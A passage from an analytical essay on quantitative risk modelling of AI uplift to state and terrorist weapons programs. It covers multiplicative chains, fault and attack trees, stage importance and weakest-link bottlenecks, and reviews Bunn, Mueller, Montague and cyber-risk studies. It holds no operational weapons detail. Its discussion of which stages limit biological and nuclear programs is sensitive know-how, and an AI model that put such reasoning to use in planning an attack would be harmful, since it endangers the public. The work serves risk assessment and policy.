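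Persistence also separates the two cases. Righetti's estimates of laboratory success allow for people who give up. Of those who put in one month of effort, about 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six and 8 percent for twelve. Yet the surveyed experts expected most successes among science graduates to come from people who kept going for at least six months. If AI brought success forward from the twelfth month to the third, four times as many people would still be trying at that point. A state institute with salaried staff and a five-year plan would gain much less in this way.

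### Two answers about nuclear terrorism

Multiplying probabilities can also give very different answers to the same question. In the 2000s, Matthew Bunn of Harvard and the political scientist John Mueller of Ohio State University each used chains of probabilities to assess whether terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack. Bunn found a substantial danger, and Mueller found almost none.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, offered a numerical example with two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group could try to acquire a weapon or the material for one in four ways, and weighting each by how often a group would choose it gives an average chance of success of 0.20. The group then has a 0.4 chance of turning what it acquired into a working weapon and a 0.7 chance of delivering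 it. The chance that an attempt leads to an attack is:

0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4 percent, and over ten years it is 29 percent. Bunn called his inputs one plausible set of values and invited readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of making a working weapon cuts the ten-year figure to 8 percent. Bunn added that even a 1 percent risk per decade would justify a wide range of precautions, given the damage an attack would do.

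Mueller divided the task much more finely. According to Kwok's summary, he drew on work by the security scholar Michael Levi to list 20 steps, with failure at any one of them ending the attempt. Each step might be "not impossible" by itself, but completing all 20 could be nearly impossible. In a reply for Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham Allison quoted Mueller's conclusion that the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "seems to be vanishingly small".

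Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite Mueller for the lowest estimate they found, one in three billion a year. Allison's estimate is the highest in their range, at more than one in two.

Twenty steps with a one-in-three chance each would give an overall chance of about one in 3.5 billion, close to the figure attributed to Mueller. Three steps at the same odds would give 1/27, or 3.7 percent, not far below Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from multiplying 20 steps instead of three, rather than from greater pessimism about each step.

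For a 20-step chain to match Bunn's 5.6 percent, the average chance per step would have to be about 87 percent. The dispute is then over whether a group that has already completed ten difficult steps has a one-in-three chance at the eleventh or closer to nine in ten. One in three seems too low an average for such a group, since many of the later steps require the same money, skill and secrecy it used in the earlier ones. Also, not every failure would have to end the attempt. If the group could try each step twice, with the same odds each time, the chance of completing all 20 would rise from one in 3.5 billion to about one in 127,000.

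That makes the extremely low figure hard to defend, but Bunn's figure could still be wrong. Bunn counted between three and six known attempts at acquisition over the previous fifteen years, none of which led to an attack. Six attempts would all fail about 71 percent of the time if the true chance of success per attempt were 5.6 percent, and almost always if it were practically zero, so the record fits both views almost equally well.

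Downes and Hobbs conclude that such estimates are misleading because there is too little relevant experience to calibrate them. They point out that Bunn's figures for the black market are based on two groups, neither of which obtained nuclear material. They think a model is more useful for finding disagreements that deserve research than for estimating the overall risk. Bunn also wrote that the risk can't be calculated reliably, and that the model's value lay in making assumptions explicit and comparing policies.

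### Long products of guesses

Mueller's chain illustrates a general objection to the multiplicative model. People rarely feel sure enough about an unfamiliar step to give it a 95 or 99 percent chance, so they choose a lower number. Each guess looks reasonable, but the product of many such guesses approaches zero whatever the subject. Suppose the true chance at each step is 90 percent and a cautious analyst puts it at 70 percent. Over ten steps, the analyst gets 2.8 percent when the true figure is 35 percent. Over 20 steps, the analyst gets 0.08 percent instead of 12 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 150.

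The reply is that the guesses are at fault, because the chain rule is exact for any number of steps if each chance is conditional on success so far. In Righetti's example from surgery, a procedure has 14 steps and the risk of a mistake at each is 3 percent, as in one study of surgeons. The chance of completing it without a mistake appears to be 0.97¹⁴ ≈ 65 percent. But a surgeon who has completed ten steps without a mistake is probably better than average, so the chance of success at the eleventh is higher than 97 percent. Treating the steps as independent therefore makes the estimated chance of completing the procedure without a mistake too low.

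Righetti applied the same reasoning to operational success. Four independent hurdles, each with a 30 percent chance of failure, would give an overall chance of success of 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 percent. Righetti compared this estimate with a database of attempts by terrorists to acquire unconventional weapons. Of 581 recorded attempts, 45 percent succeeded, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. Righetti then raised the estimate for people able enough to have succeeded in the laboratory.

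Comparing the product for a whole stage with the rate at which similar efforts have succeeded is the best protection against a long product of guesses, because it tests several steps at once. If the product is far below that rate, the individual guesses are probably too low or not conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The check depends on the quality of the historical data, and databases tend to miss failed attempts that nobody noticed, which makes success look more common than it is.

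Using fewer steps reduces the bias but introduces an opposite one, because an analyst who considers a stage as a whole can easily forget ways it might fail that a detailed list would bring to mind. Estimates therefore tend to be too high with short chains and too low with long ones. The product also covers only one route, so it understates the chances of a program that has alternatives.

An analyst whose cautious guesses put a state program's chance of success at each step too low will underestimate the danger it already poses and exaggerate how much AI could add. In the 20-step example, the true chance is 0.9 per step. An analyst who puts it at 0.7 will think the actor almost certain to fail, and so believe that help that made every step certain to succeed could multiply its chances by more than 1,200. At the true value, the same help could multiply them by only about 8.

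## Fault trees and attack trees: alternative routes and shared causes

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage accounts for only one route through a program, so it leaves out the chance of success that a second route would add. The result can also be wrong when one influence, such as the quality of the staff, affects several stages. Engineers met both problems when they tried to calculate how often complicated machines fail. Their main tool, the fault tree, handles alternative routes well but shared causes less well.

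### From failed machines to capable adversaries

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, back to the smaller failures that could cause it. Gates show how those failures combine. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces such methods to American aerospace and missile programs of the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo program, NASA calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. The result was so low that the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Apollo later landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts.

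After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment, which uses these trees to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taught a course on the subject since 1975, according to *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which became the leading reference.

An attack tree is like a fault tree, except that the event at the top is something an adversary wants. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) used the example of a safe. A thief can open it by cutting through the door or by learning the combination, so an OR gate joins these two routes. Overhearing the combination requires an AND gate, because the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

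Attack trees and fault trees use the same logic, but an attack tree traces how a program succeeds and a fault tree traces how it fails. An attack tree joins the stages of a weapons program with an AND gate, because every stage must succeed. A fault tree joins them with an OR gate, because the failure of any stage stops the program. If a stage has two alternative routes, the attack tree joins those routes with an OR gate, because either can complete the stage. The fault tree joins them with an AND gate, because the stage fails only if both routes fail.

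### Rules for the gates

The gates work differently for each quantity. A patent application that Schneier filed in 1996 lists cost, time and probability among the values a tree can calculate. The usual rules are:

| Quantity | AND gate (all inputs needed) | OR gate (any input is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Multiply the chances, each given success so far | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure, if the program tries every route and they are independent |
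| Cost | Add the costs | Take the cheapest route |
| Time | Add the times in sequence, or take the longest in parallel | Take the fastest route |

The additive and multiplicative models are therefore both rules for AND gates, applied to different quantities. An OR gate follows a different rule, under which the best route may be the only one that matters.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to pay $20,000 to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's salary so that the bribe costs $80,000, the thief switches to another method that costs $60,000. The theft then costs only $40,000 more, even though the bribe costs $60,000 more. AI could instead lower the cost of a method, but halving the cost of the $60,000 method would not make the theft cheaper while the bribe still cost $20,000.

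The rules for cost and time at an OR gate assume that the chosen route works. If it might fail, the program has to decide whether to try its routes together or in turn. Suppose Stage C has two routes, X with a 0.3 chance of success and Y with a 0.2 chance, and each takes 36 months and costs 60 units. Trying both at once takes 36 months and costs 120 units. Trying X first, and Y only if X fails, takes about 61 months on average and costs an average of 60 + 0.7 × 60 = 102 units. The chance of completing the stage is the same either way, so trying both at once saves about 25 months on average for an extra 18 units.

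### A second route for Stage C

If X and Y are independent and the program tries both, Stage C fails only when both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.56 = 0.44

The second route raises the program's overall chance of success from 10.4 to 15.2 percent, although it is worse than the first.

Some programs can afford only one route. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call this a CHOICE gate: either route would do, but picking one rules out the other. A program that knows which route is better gets a 0.3 chance from X, and Y adds nothing. AI help with the two routes then has very different effects:

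| AI help | Stage C if the program tries both | Stage C if it tries only the better one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Y rises from 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Y rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| X rises from 0.3 to 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| X and Y both rise by a quarter | 0.53 | 0.375 |

If the program can attempt only one route, improving Y doesn't help until Y's chance of success exceeds X's. Doubling Y's chance to 0.4 then raises the stage's chance by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, because the program would otherwise have chosen X.

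When the program tries both routes, improving either one helps, but the gains partly overlap, unlike gains at successive stages, which reinforce each other. Raising the chances of both X and Y by a quarter raises the stage's chance by a factor of only 1.21, because some of the programs that better odds on Y would help have already succeeded with X.

An analyst can also overestimate the chance of success by applying the OR rule to whole versions of a program rather than to the stage where they differ. The invented program has a 10.4 percent chance of success using X and a 6.9 percent chance using Y. Combining those totals with the OR rule gives 16.6 percent, which is too high because both versions share stages A, B, D and E, and a failure at any of those stages stops both. Murray and colleagues advise calculating the shared parts directly. Here that means applying the OR rule only to Stage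 C, which gives 15.2 percent.

### Which stage matters most

A tree can have hundreds of parts, so engineers need a way to rank them. One standard measure, which the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed in 1969, compares the system's chance of success when a part is certain to work with its chance when the part is certain to fail:

Birnbaum importance of stage i = P(success, if stage i succeeds) − P(success, if stage i fails)

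A stage's importance also equals the rate at which the overall chance of success rises with the stage's own chance. In a plain chain, the program fails if any stage fails, so a stage's importance is the product of the other stages' chances. For Stage A that is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.115, and for Stage C it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.346.

| Stage | Chance of success | Importance with one route at C | Importance with both routes at C |
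|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.169 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.190 |
| C | 0.3, or 0.44 with both routes | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.253 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.190 |

One percentage point at Stage C raises the program's chance of success as much as three points at Stage A. This is consistent with the multiplicative model, in which a 10 percent gain has the same effect at any stage. That gain is nine points at Stage A and three at Stage C, and each adds about one point to the program's chance. Birnbaum importance is more useful when a test measures AI help in percentage points.

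The expected benefit of AI at a stage is the stage's importance multiplied by the improvement AI can deliver there. That improvement may be small even where importance is high. AI might add ten points at Stage D but only one at Stage C. Importance also changes as the program changes. Opening a second route at Stage C increases the value of help at every other stage by 47 percent, because more programs get past C to benefit from it. An analyst who measured AI's help stage by stage before that route existed would have to recalculate it.

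### Shared causes

Reactor designers install backup pumps so that one failure does not cause an accident. The backup helps much less if both pumps share a power supply, since a fault in that supply can stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a weapons program, the common cause may be the quality of the staff, the government's commitment, or a purchasing network that serves several stages.

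Suppose that half of all programs are strong and succeed at each of five stages with probability 0.9, while the other half are weak and succeed at each with probability 0.5. The average chance of success at a stage is 0.7, and raising it to the fifth power gives 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent. But the strong programs complete all five stages 59 percent of the time and the weak ones 3 percent, so the average chance of completing all five is 31 percent.

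The chain rule still gives the right answer. Programs that get further are better than average, like the surgeons in Righetti's example, so the chance of success at each of the five stages, given success so far, rises from about 0.70 to 0.76, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87. The product of these chances is 31 percent.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on alternative routes. Suppose that strong programs have a 0.5 chance with route X and 0.35 with route Y, while weak ones have 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.2. Strong programs complete Stage C 67.5 percent of the time and weak ones 14.5 percent, for an average of 41 percent instead of 44. A program that fails with X is probably a weak one, so it is less likely to succeed with Y. An analyst who ignores shared causes will usually underestimate a long chain's chance of success and overestimate the value of a backup.

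Murray and colleagues note that ordinary trees handle shared causes poorly. They use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. An analyst can draw staff quality as one event with arrows to every stage it affects, then calculate the result separately for strong and weak staff, as in the example above. This requires more information than a tree because the analyst has to estimate each stage's chance under every condition.

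### One AI system at many stages

A program that uses the same AI system throughout has a new common cause, since the system can help at many stages if it is good at this kind of work but may also mislead the staff at many of them if it has a consistent weakness.

Suppose a system is equally likely to raise every stage's chance of success in the invented program by a tenth or to lower every one by a tenth. Its average effect on each stage is zero, but the program's chance of success becomes either 16.7 percent or 6.1 percent, which average 11.4 percent, up from 10.4. With five unrelated systems, one for each stage and all with the same odds, the average would stay at 10.4 percent. Tests that averaged the effect on each stage separately would find no uplift in either case.

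A state can improve those odds by testing the system on problems whose answers it already knows. If it could recognise a misleading system and stop using it, its average chance would be 13.5 percent. The less its staff can check the system's work, the smaller this benefit would be.

Having an AI system check its own work can also make mistakes harder to catch. If one calculation in ten contains an error and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of the errors, 1 percent of calculations pass review with a mistake. If the same AI system does the review and misses half of its own errors, 5 percent do. Faster review could then lead to a failure several stages later, when it is much harder to correct.

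### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed public models of AI uplift that use these gates concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack, and some steps contain AND, OR or CHOICE gates.

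The increase in risk is also a product, so Murray and colleagues used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to divide the credit for it among the four factors. A factor that grows 1.56-fold gets twice the credit of one that grows 1.25-fold, because 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. No single factor was the main driver in all nine models. Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine with the best AI of October 2025.

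The estimated risk fell in the model of state espionage, where all four factors declined. The stated reasons were that AI tools of the time would cause friction in a highly skilled operation and might mislead its staff, which is the unfavourable kind of common cause. The evidence for this is weak. The estimates came from an AI model playing five security experts, and its ranges tended to be narrower than the baseline ranges, which by itself lowered some of the averages. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, and expected a much larger increase in risk there than the AI did.

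These models treat each step as either a success or a failure. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a partial success can change the odds of later steps. For example, an intruder who gets into a network but leaves traces has completed that step but is more likely to fail at a later one. They made a partial exception for some preparatory steps, setting their chance of success at 100 percent and counting the quality of the preparation in the chances of the steps that followed.

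The same simplification could hide uplift in a weapons program. Suppose that Stage B of the invented program succeeds 80 percent of the time, but only half of those successes produce a good result. Stage C has a 0.4 chance of success after a good result and a 0.2 chance after a poor one, so its average is still 0.3. If AI made every Stage B success produce a good result, the stage would still succeed 80 percent of the time, and a pass-or-fail test of Stage B would show no uplift. But the chance of success at Stage C would rise to 0.4, and the program's overall chance would rise by a third.

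To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not estimate AI's effect on steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success. Over a long chain, this shortcut could miss much of the possible gain. Five steps at 85 percent each have a 44 percent chance of all succeeding, and AI help that made every step certain to succeed would multiply that chance by 2.25.

### A biological model without a final number

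*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to express the capability thresholds of several AI companies in a common unit, expected harm. Its illustrative example of a cyberattack chain used step estimates from the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues and gave an 8.4 percent chance of success. Varying just two of the steps over plausible ranges moved the result between about 5 and 12 percent. According to the paper, AI models first completed a simulated 32-step network attack in April 2026, so the 2025 estimates of what AI adds are already out of date.

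For biological weapons, they divided an attack into six stages and multiplied the chance of success at each, given success at all the earlier ones. Each chance also depends on the level of actor, from novices to state programs, to reflect how skill affects several stages. They gave no estimates for these chances because nobody has yet collected suitable ones from experts. Their cyber chain doesn't adjust for the level of actor and ignores correlation between steps.

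Two of the six stages, acquisition and delivery, are OR gates because an actor may have more than one way to complete them. Anterola and colleagues warn that multiplying one small probability per stage can therefore understate the risk. If each stage had a 0.5 chance of success, the product would be 1.6 percent. A second, independent route with the same odds at both acquisition and delivery would raise it to 3.5 percent. The warning applies when the analyst estimates the chance of success by a single route, because an estimate of completing the stage by any means already includes the alternatives.

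The paper argues that large gains at the stages limited by information may add little while the physical stages remain very difficult. This holds for absolute risk, but doubling the chance of success at an early stage would still double the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues expect the physical barriers to weaken as laboratory automation improves, so they treat this reassurance as temporary.

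The paper does not put a number on the biological risk because there is too little evidence for any of the three quantities it would have to multiply. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero in the modern record, nobody has observed an actor complete the whole chain, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but there are no recorded outcomes to check their estimates against. There is also no AI test that covers the full chain, is accepted by the field, and is still hard enough that the best models fall short of the top score. The uplift figures the paper collects from company trials come from small samples.

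Experts also disagree about the structure of the tree. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether acquisition and delivery offer enough separate routes to count as OR gates, and suggest that this may depend on the actor. A state is more likely than a small group to have the resources to try several routes, so a stage that is an OR gate for a state could be a bottleneck for a small group.

### When the adversary chooses

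In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment built on an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches forward through what might follow. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, much as they would for an earthquake or an equipment failure, even though some branches, such as the target and weapon, were choices the terrorists would make.

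The department asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) was severely critical. The committee found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and more detail than the data could support. It also objected to how the assessment represented terrorists. The report's chapter *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management and Reduction* points out that terrorists can respond to a defence by attacking somewhere else, whereas building stronger houses does not change the chance of an earthquake.

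In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues, used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to illustrate the problem. Experts would have given a small probability to the choice of target and another to the choice of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant, even though the attackers chose their plan deliberately rather than at random.

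Multiplying small probabilities in an event tree is sound in itself, because the tree adds all its branches together at the end. But the result is misleading if the analyst averages over plans that a capable adversary would reject. Suppose an adversary has ten possible plans, one with a 50 percent chance of success and nine with a 5 percent chance. An analyst who treats all ten as equally likely estimates a 9.5 percent chance of success, but an adversary who can recognise the best plan has a 50 percent chance. Blocking that plan leaves both figures at 5 percent, so the adversary's chance falls by 45 percentage points while the analyst's estimate falls by only 4.5.

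The committee proposed three replacements: a decision model that treats the terrorists' actions as choices; a three-step model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender reacts; and a model based on game theory. All three calculate the adversary's best action instead of using experts' estimates of how likely each action is. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, leaving the department to decide which ones met that description.

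Gerald Brown, one of the five committee members, also led the study of the 200-task nuclear project, which follows the same principle. In that model, the state picks its best route after each delay, so analysts don't have to guess the probability that it will choose each one. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism instead weighted each way of acquiring a weapon by how often a group would choose it, the practice the committee criticised.

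Assuming that a program always picks the best route can also mislead, because real governments pick routes for political reasons or without knowing the odds. If the invented program can try only one route at Stage C and picks at random, its chance of success there is 0.25, the average of X and Y. If it always picks the better one, the chance is 0.3. AI that only helped the program choose the better route would raise its overall chance of success from 8.6 to 10.4 percent, a factor of 1.2, without improving any route. Tests of single tasks would miss that gain, and Murray and colleagues say their cyber models only partly capture help with planning and strategy.

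## The weakest-link model: one step that sets the result

A program with several routes through a stage can use the best one, but it has to get through every stage, including the worst. In the weakest-link model, the worst stage alone determines the result, so AI could transform the other four stages of a five-stage program without making a state any more dangerous.

### Output as a minimum

The model fits production best. If qᵢ is the yearly capacity of stage i, counted in units of finished output, the program's yearly output Q is:

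Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Every unit in the invented program has to pass through Stage C, which can handle only 4 a year, so the program produces 4 units a year. Stage A needs only a fifth of its capacity to keep up.

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | Output | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 25% more everywhere except C | 25 | 18.75 | 4 | 12.5 | 15 | 4 | 1.00 |
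| 25% more at C only | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 1.25 |
| C tripled | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2.50 |
| C tripled and 25% more at D | 20 | 15 | 12 | 12.5 | 12 | 12 | 3.00 |

Tripling C's capacity raises output only 2.5 times, because Stage D can't handle more than 10 units a year. D is now the binding step, much as shortening a project's critical path can make another path critical. A 25 percent gain at D would have added nothing before, but now it adds two units a year.

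The uplift in output can't exceed the uplift at the stage that was worst to begin with, which here is Stage C. An analyst who knows only how much AI helps at Stage C therefore has an upper limit for the whole program. Results from the other four stages can only lower that limit.

Reducing waste at a later stage can raise output even if the bottleneck stage runs no faster, but counting capacity in finished units hides this. Suppose Stage C makes 8 batches a year and Stage E spoils half of them, which leaves 4 finished units. If AI cut the losses at E to a quarter of the batches, the same 8 batches would yield 6 units, an increase of 50%. A test of AI help at E would have to measure waste as well as speed to detect this gain.

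The minimum also doesn't show when the first unit will be ready, and it doesn't limit a government that wants only three units a year. It holds only if the program can't move idle staff or money from A to C.

### A hard step is not always a limiting one

According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, AI researchers concentrate on how AI could help make a biological weapon, while biosecurity practitioners concentrate on the most critical limiting factors. The practitioners' approach is safe only if speedups in other steps don't change the result.

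Stage C is the worst stage of the invented program in every respect, but it alone sets the result only for output. Raising the capacity of every other stage by 25 percent leaves yearly output at 4 units. Making those stages 25 percent faster makes the sequential program 1.11 times as fast. Multiplying their chances of success by 1.25, up to a maximum of 100 percent each, raises the program's overall chance from 10.4 to 22.5 percent. It is reasonable to call C "the bottleneck" in all three cases, but an analyst who then ignored the other stages would miss a doubling of the chance of success.

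Anterola and colleagues write that the chance of completing a whole biological attack cannot exceed the chance of completing its least likely stage. This is true of any chain of required steps, but the overall chance may be far below that limit. In the invented program, the limit is 30 percent, nearly three times the actual chance.

The multiplicative and weakest-link models give similar results when the other stages are almost certain to succeed, because the product of the probabilities is then close to the smallest one. If A, B, D and E each had a 0.98 chance, the program would succeed 27.7 percent of the time, and perfect help at all four would add only 2.3 percentage points. Whether this applies to a state program depends on how good it already is at everything except its hardest step.

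### Actors of different strength

*Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, models this dependence on the actor. Each actor has a power that combines its money, skill and equipment. The actor's chance of success at a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero when the actor is far too weak, rises as power approaches the level the step requires, and levels off near 1. The steps are independent, and the number of actors follows a power law, so each doubling of power reduces the number of actors by the same factor.

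A simple pair of formulas with these shapes is:

chance of success at a step = x² / (x² + d²)

number of actors with power x ∝ 1 / x²

Here x is the actor's power and d is the difficulty of the step, defined so that an actor with x = d has an even chance of completing it. Multiplying the chance that an actor of a given power completes the whole chain by the number of actors with that power shows which actors are most likely to be behind a success.

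If the chain has n equally difficult steps, the most likely perpetrator has a power of d × √(n − 1), where d is the power needed for an even chance at one step. That is three times d for ten steps and twice d for five. With a single step, the weakest actors are the most likely perpetrators, because their numbers outweigh their poor odds. The paper therefore finds that fewer steps favour weaker actors. This result depends on how the chance of success and the number of actors vary with power. If the chance of success fell more steeply with declining power than the number of actors rose, powerful actors would still be the most likely perpetrators even with a single step.

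How many hard steps will remain in future is therefore disputed. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* in effect forecasts that few will remain. It assigns most of the risk to non-state actors, on the grounds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI might make them available.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. The formulas above show why. Suppose a chain has four steps of difficulty 1 and one of difficulty 10:

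| Actor's power | Chance at each easy step | Chance at the hard step | Whole chain | Whole chain if the easy steps become certain | Whole chain if the hard step becomes half as difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.06% | 1.0% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 90% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 77% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% | 89.6% | 90% | 97% |

For the actor with a power of 10, perfect help at all four easy steps adds two percentage points to the chance of success, while halving the difficulty of the hard step adds 29. The order reverses for the weakest actor if the gain is measured as a ratio. Help with the easy steps multiplies its chance by 16 and help with the hard step by only about 4, but its chance is at most 1% either way.

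In this example, the weakest-link model is therefore a good approximation for a strong state but a poor one for a middling state. For the actor with a power of 3, the chance of success rises by half when the easy steps become certain.

The approximation becomes exact if the S-shaped curves are so steep that every actor either can or can't do each step. For example, out of 100 programs, 90 might be able to do Stage A, 80 Stage B, 30 Stage C, 60 Stage D and 80 Stage E. If the 30 that can do Stage C can also do every other stage, 30 programs would finish. If the number that can do Stage D rose from 60 to 75, 30 would still finish, because the 15 additional programs can't do Stage C.

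A rich government may have weak scientists, so its worst step may be one that other states find easy. A single number for power can't represent this, because it implies that whoever is better at one step is better at all of them.

### One late test that outweighs the rest

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for one class of weapon a single step is so much harder than the others that it decides who can succeed at all. The class consists of biological weapons that are new to the defender and have effects reaching far beyond the place of use. In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

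1. What such a weapon does after its release depends almost entirely on its surroundings and very little on its own design.
2. Nobody has enough data about those surroundings to calculate the result in advance, so a developer has to test the weapon in realistic conditions.
3. Realistic tests are much slower and more expensive than laboratory work, because they involve all the outside influences that laboratories exist to keep out.
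4. Copying something with known behaviour doesn't help, because the defender knows that behaviour too.
5. Development takes many rounds of designing, building, testing and learning. Even a small change to the design calls for another test, and each round has to wait for the results of the one before.

Montague concludes that only a deliberate, well-funded effort could succeed, and that AI would make little difference to the decisive step. The developer lacks data rather than intelligence. Montague compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which mathematical skill can't solve without a value for X or Y.

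The paper puts the test at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. No measurement supports that range, but the argument would work with a far smaller gap. Suppose each round takes two months of design and construction and twelve months of testing, and a program needs ten rounds. The program takes 140 months. If AI made design and construction instantaneous, it would still take 120 months, a speedup by a factor of only about 1.17.

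The same example shows a gap in the reasoning. If AI helped the developer learn enough from each test to need five rounds instead of ten, the program would take 70 months, a speedup of 2, even though no test would run faster. Montague's premises imply that AI can't replace the test, but they leave open whether it can reduce the number of tests. A step that recurs in every round offers more room for such a reduction than a step that occurs once.

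Montague also presents the paper as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, describing them as finding most of the danger among numerous weak actors. But Sandberg and Nelson's abstract gives the opposite result for long chains, and one very hard step strengthens that result. In the formulas above, raising the difficulty of one of five steps from 1 to 10 increases the most likely perpetrator's power from 2 to about 4.6.

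### Ways around the hard step

A developer might skip the test, but Montague argues that an untested weapon would probably either fail or be only slightly new. If the developer tested in the open, the authorities could easily observe the results too. A developer who hid the results better would have to pay more to learn anything from them.

A program could instead rely on the means of delivery, so that less depends on how the weapon behaves afterwards. Montague accepts this but argues that all the effort saved on testing has to be spent on delivery. In an attack tree, this is an OR gate with two difficult routes. Montague asserts but does not show that the total effort is always the same, and the claim is least convincing for a state, whose armed forces may already have much of what the delivery route requires.

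A program could also choose a less ambitious goal that does not require the decisive test. Montague notes that past programs often preferred weapons that did not spread by themselves, because such weapons are easier to control. Known agents don't require the test either, and Montague concedes that they are still dangerous, though less so because defenders understand them. Montague also makes an exception for settings so uniform and closely managed that realistic testing would be much easier.

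The argument still holds for the extreme case, but these replies greatly weaken it for an ordinary military program. The step that limits the program depends on what the government is trying to build. An analyst who assumes the hardest imaginable goal may conclude that AI can't help, even though the state would be satisfied with something that doesn't require the hard step.

### Physical barriers that erode

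A more common version of the weakest-link argument is about manual work in general. According to this argument, language models supply information, but someone still has to obtain materials, handle them and deliver the result, and much of that takes skill that people learn only through practice.

Anterola and colleagues accept that such barriers hold actors back today, but point to evidence that AI has begun to address them. One system automates the design of laboratory procedures and is explicitly meant to help non-specialist researchers. Another has completed a full cycle from computer design to laboratory-confirmed results. A third connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist with bench work in real time. They also cite a 2025 analysis in which Brent and McKelvey dispute that practical skill is such a strong barrier, a view that Chan and colleagues also report.

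Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that none of this work demonstrates a complete path to a weapon. But each example shows that AI can help with a kind of task that once seemed beyond it. They therefore call the protection these barriers give a "monitored, time-limited assumption". A sustained rise in the estimated chances of success at the physical stages would be the warning sign. They found no AI test that could serve as an indicator for delivery, so a barrier there could weaken unnoticed.

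The weakest-link model makes the timing of such a change hard to see. In the invented program, gains at the other four stages leave output at 4 units a year for as long as C stays the same. Suppose AI has doubled the capacity of those four stages, to 40, 30, 20 and 24. If a new method then makes C five times as productive, output jumps from 4 to 20 units. Without the earlier gains, it would have risen only to 10. Years of apparently useless progress can thus take effect at once, and an evaluator who had discounted that progress would have predicted 10 units instead of 20.

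This reply is weaker against Montague's version, because a robot that speeds up laboratory work does not supply the missing data about the world outside the laboratory. Someone who accepts Montague's premises can agree that manual skill is becoming less of a barrier and still expect the late test to remain one. People concerned with past state programs have more reason to watch the laboratory, because most of those programs never faced that test.

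### What held back real programs

The best evidence about state biological programs comes from people who worked in them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former members of the American and Soviet programs, including technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said the main barrier was access to knowledge, by which she meant knowledge that documents can't fully convey.

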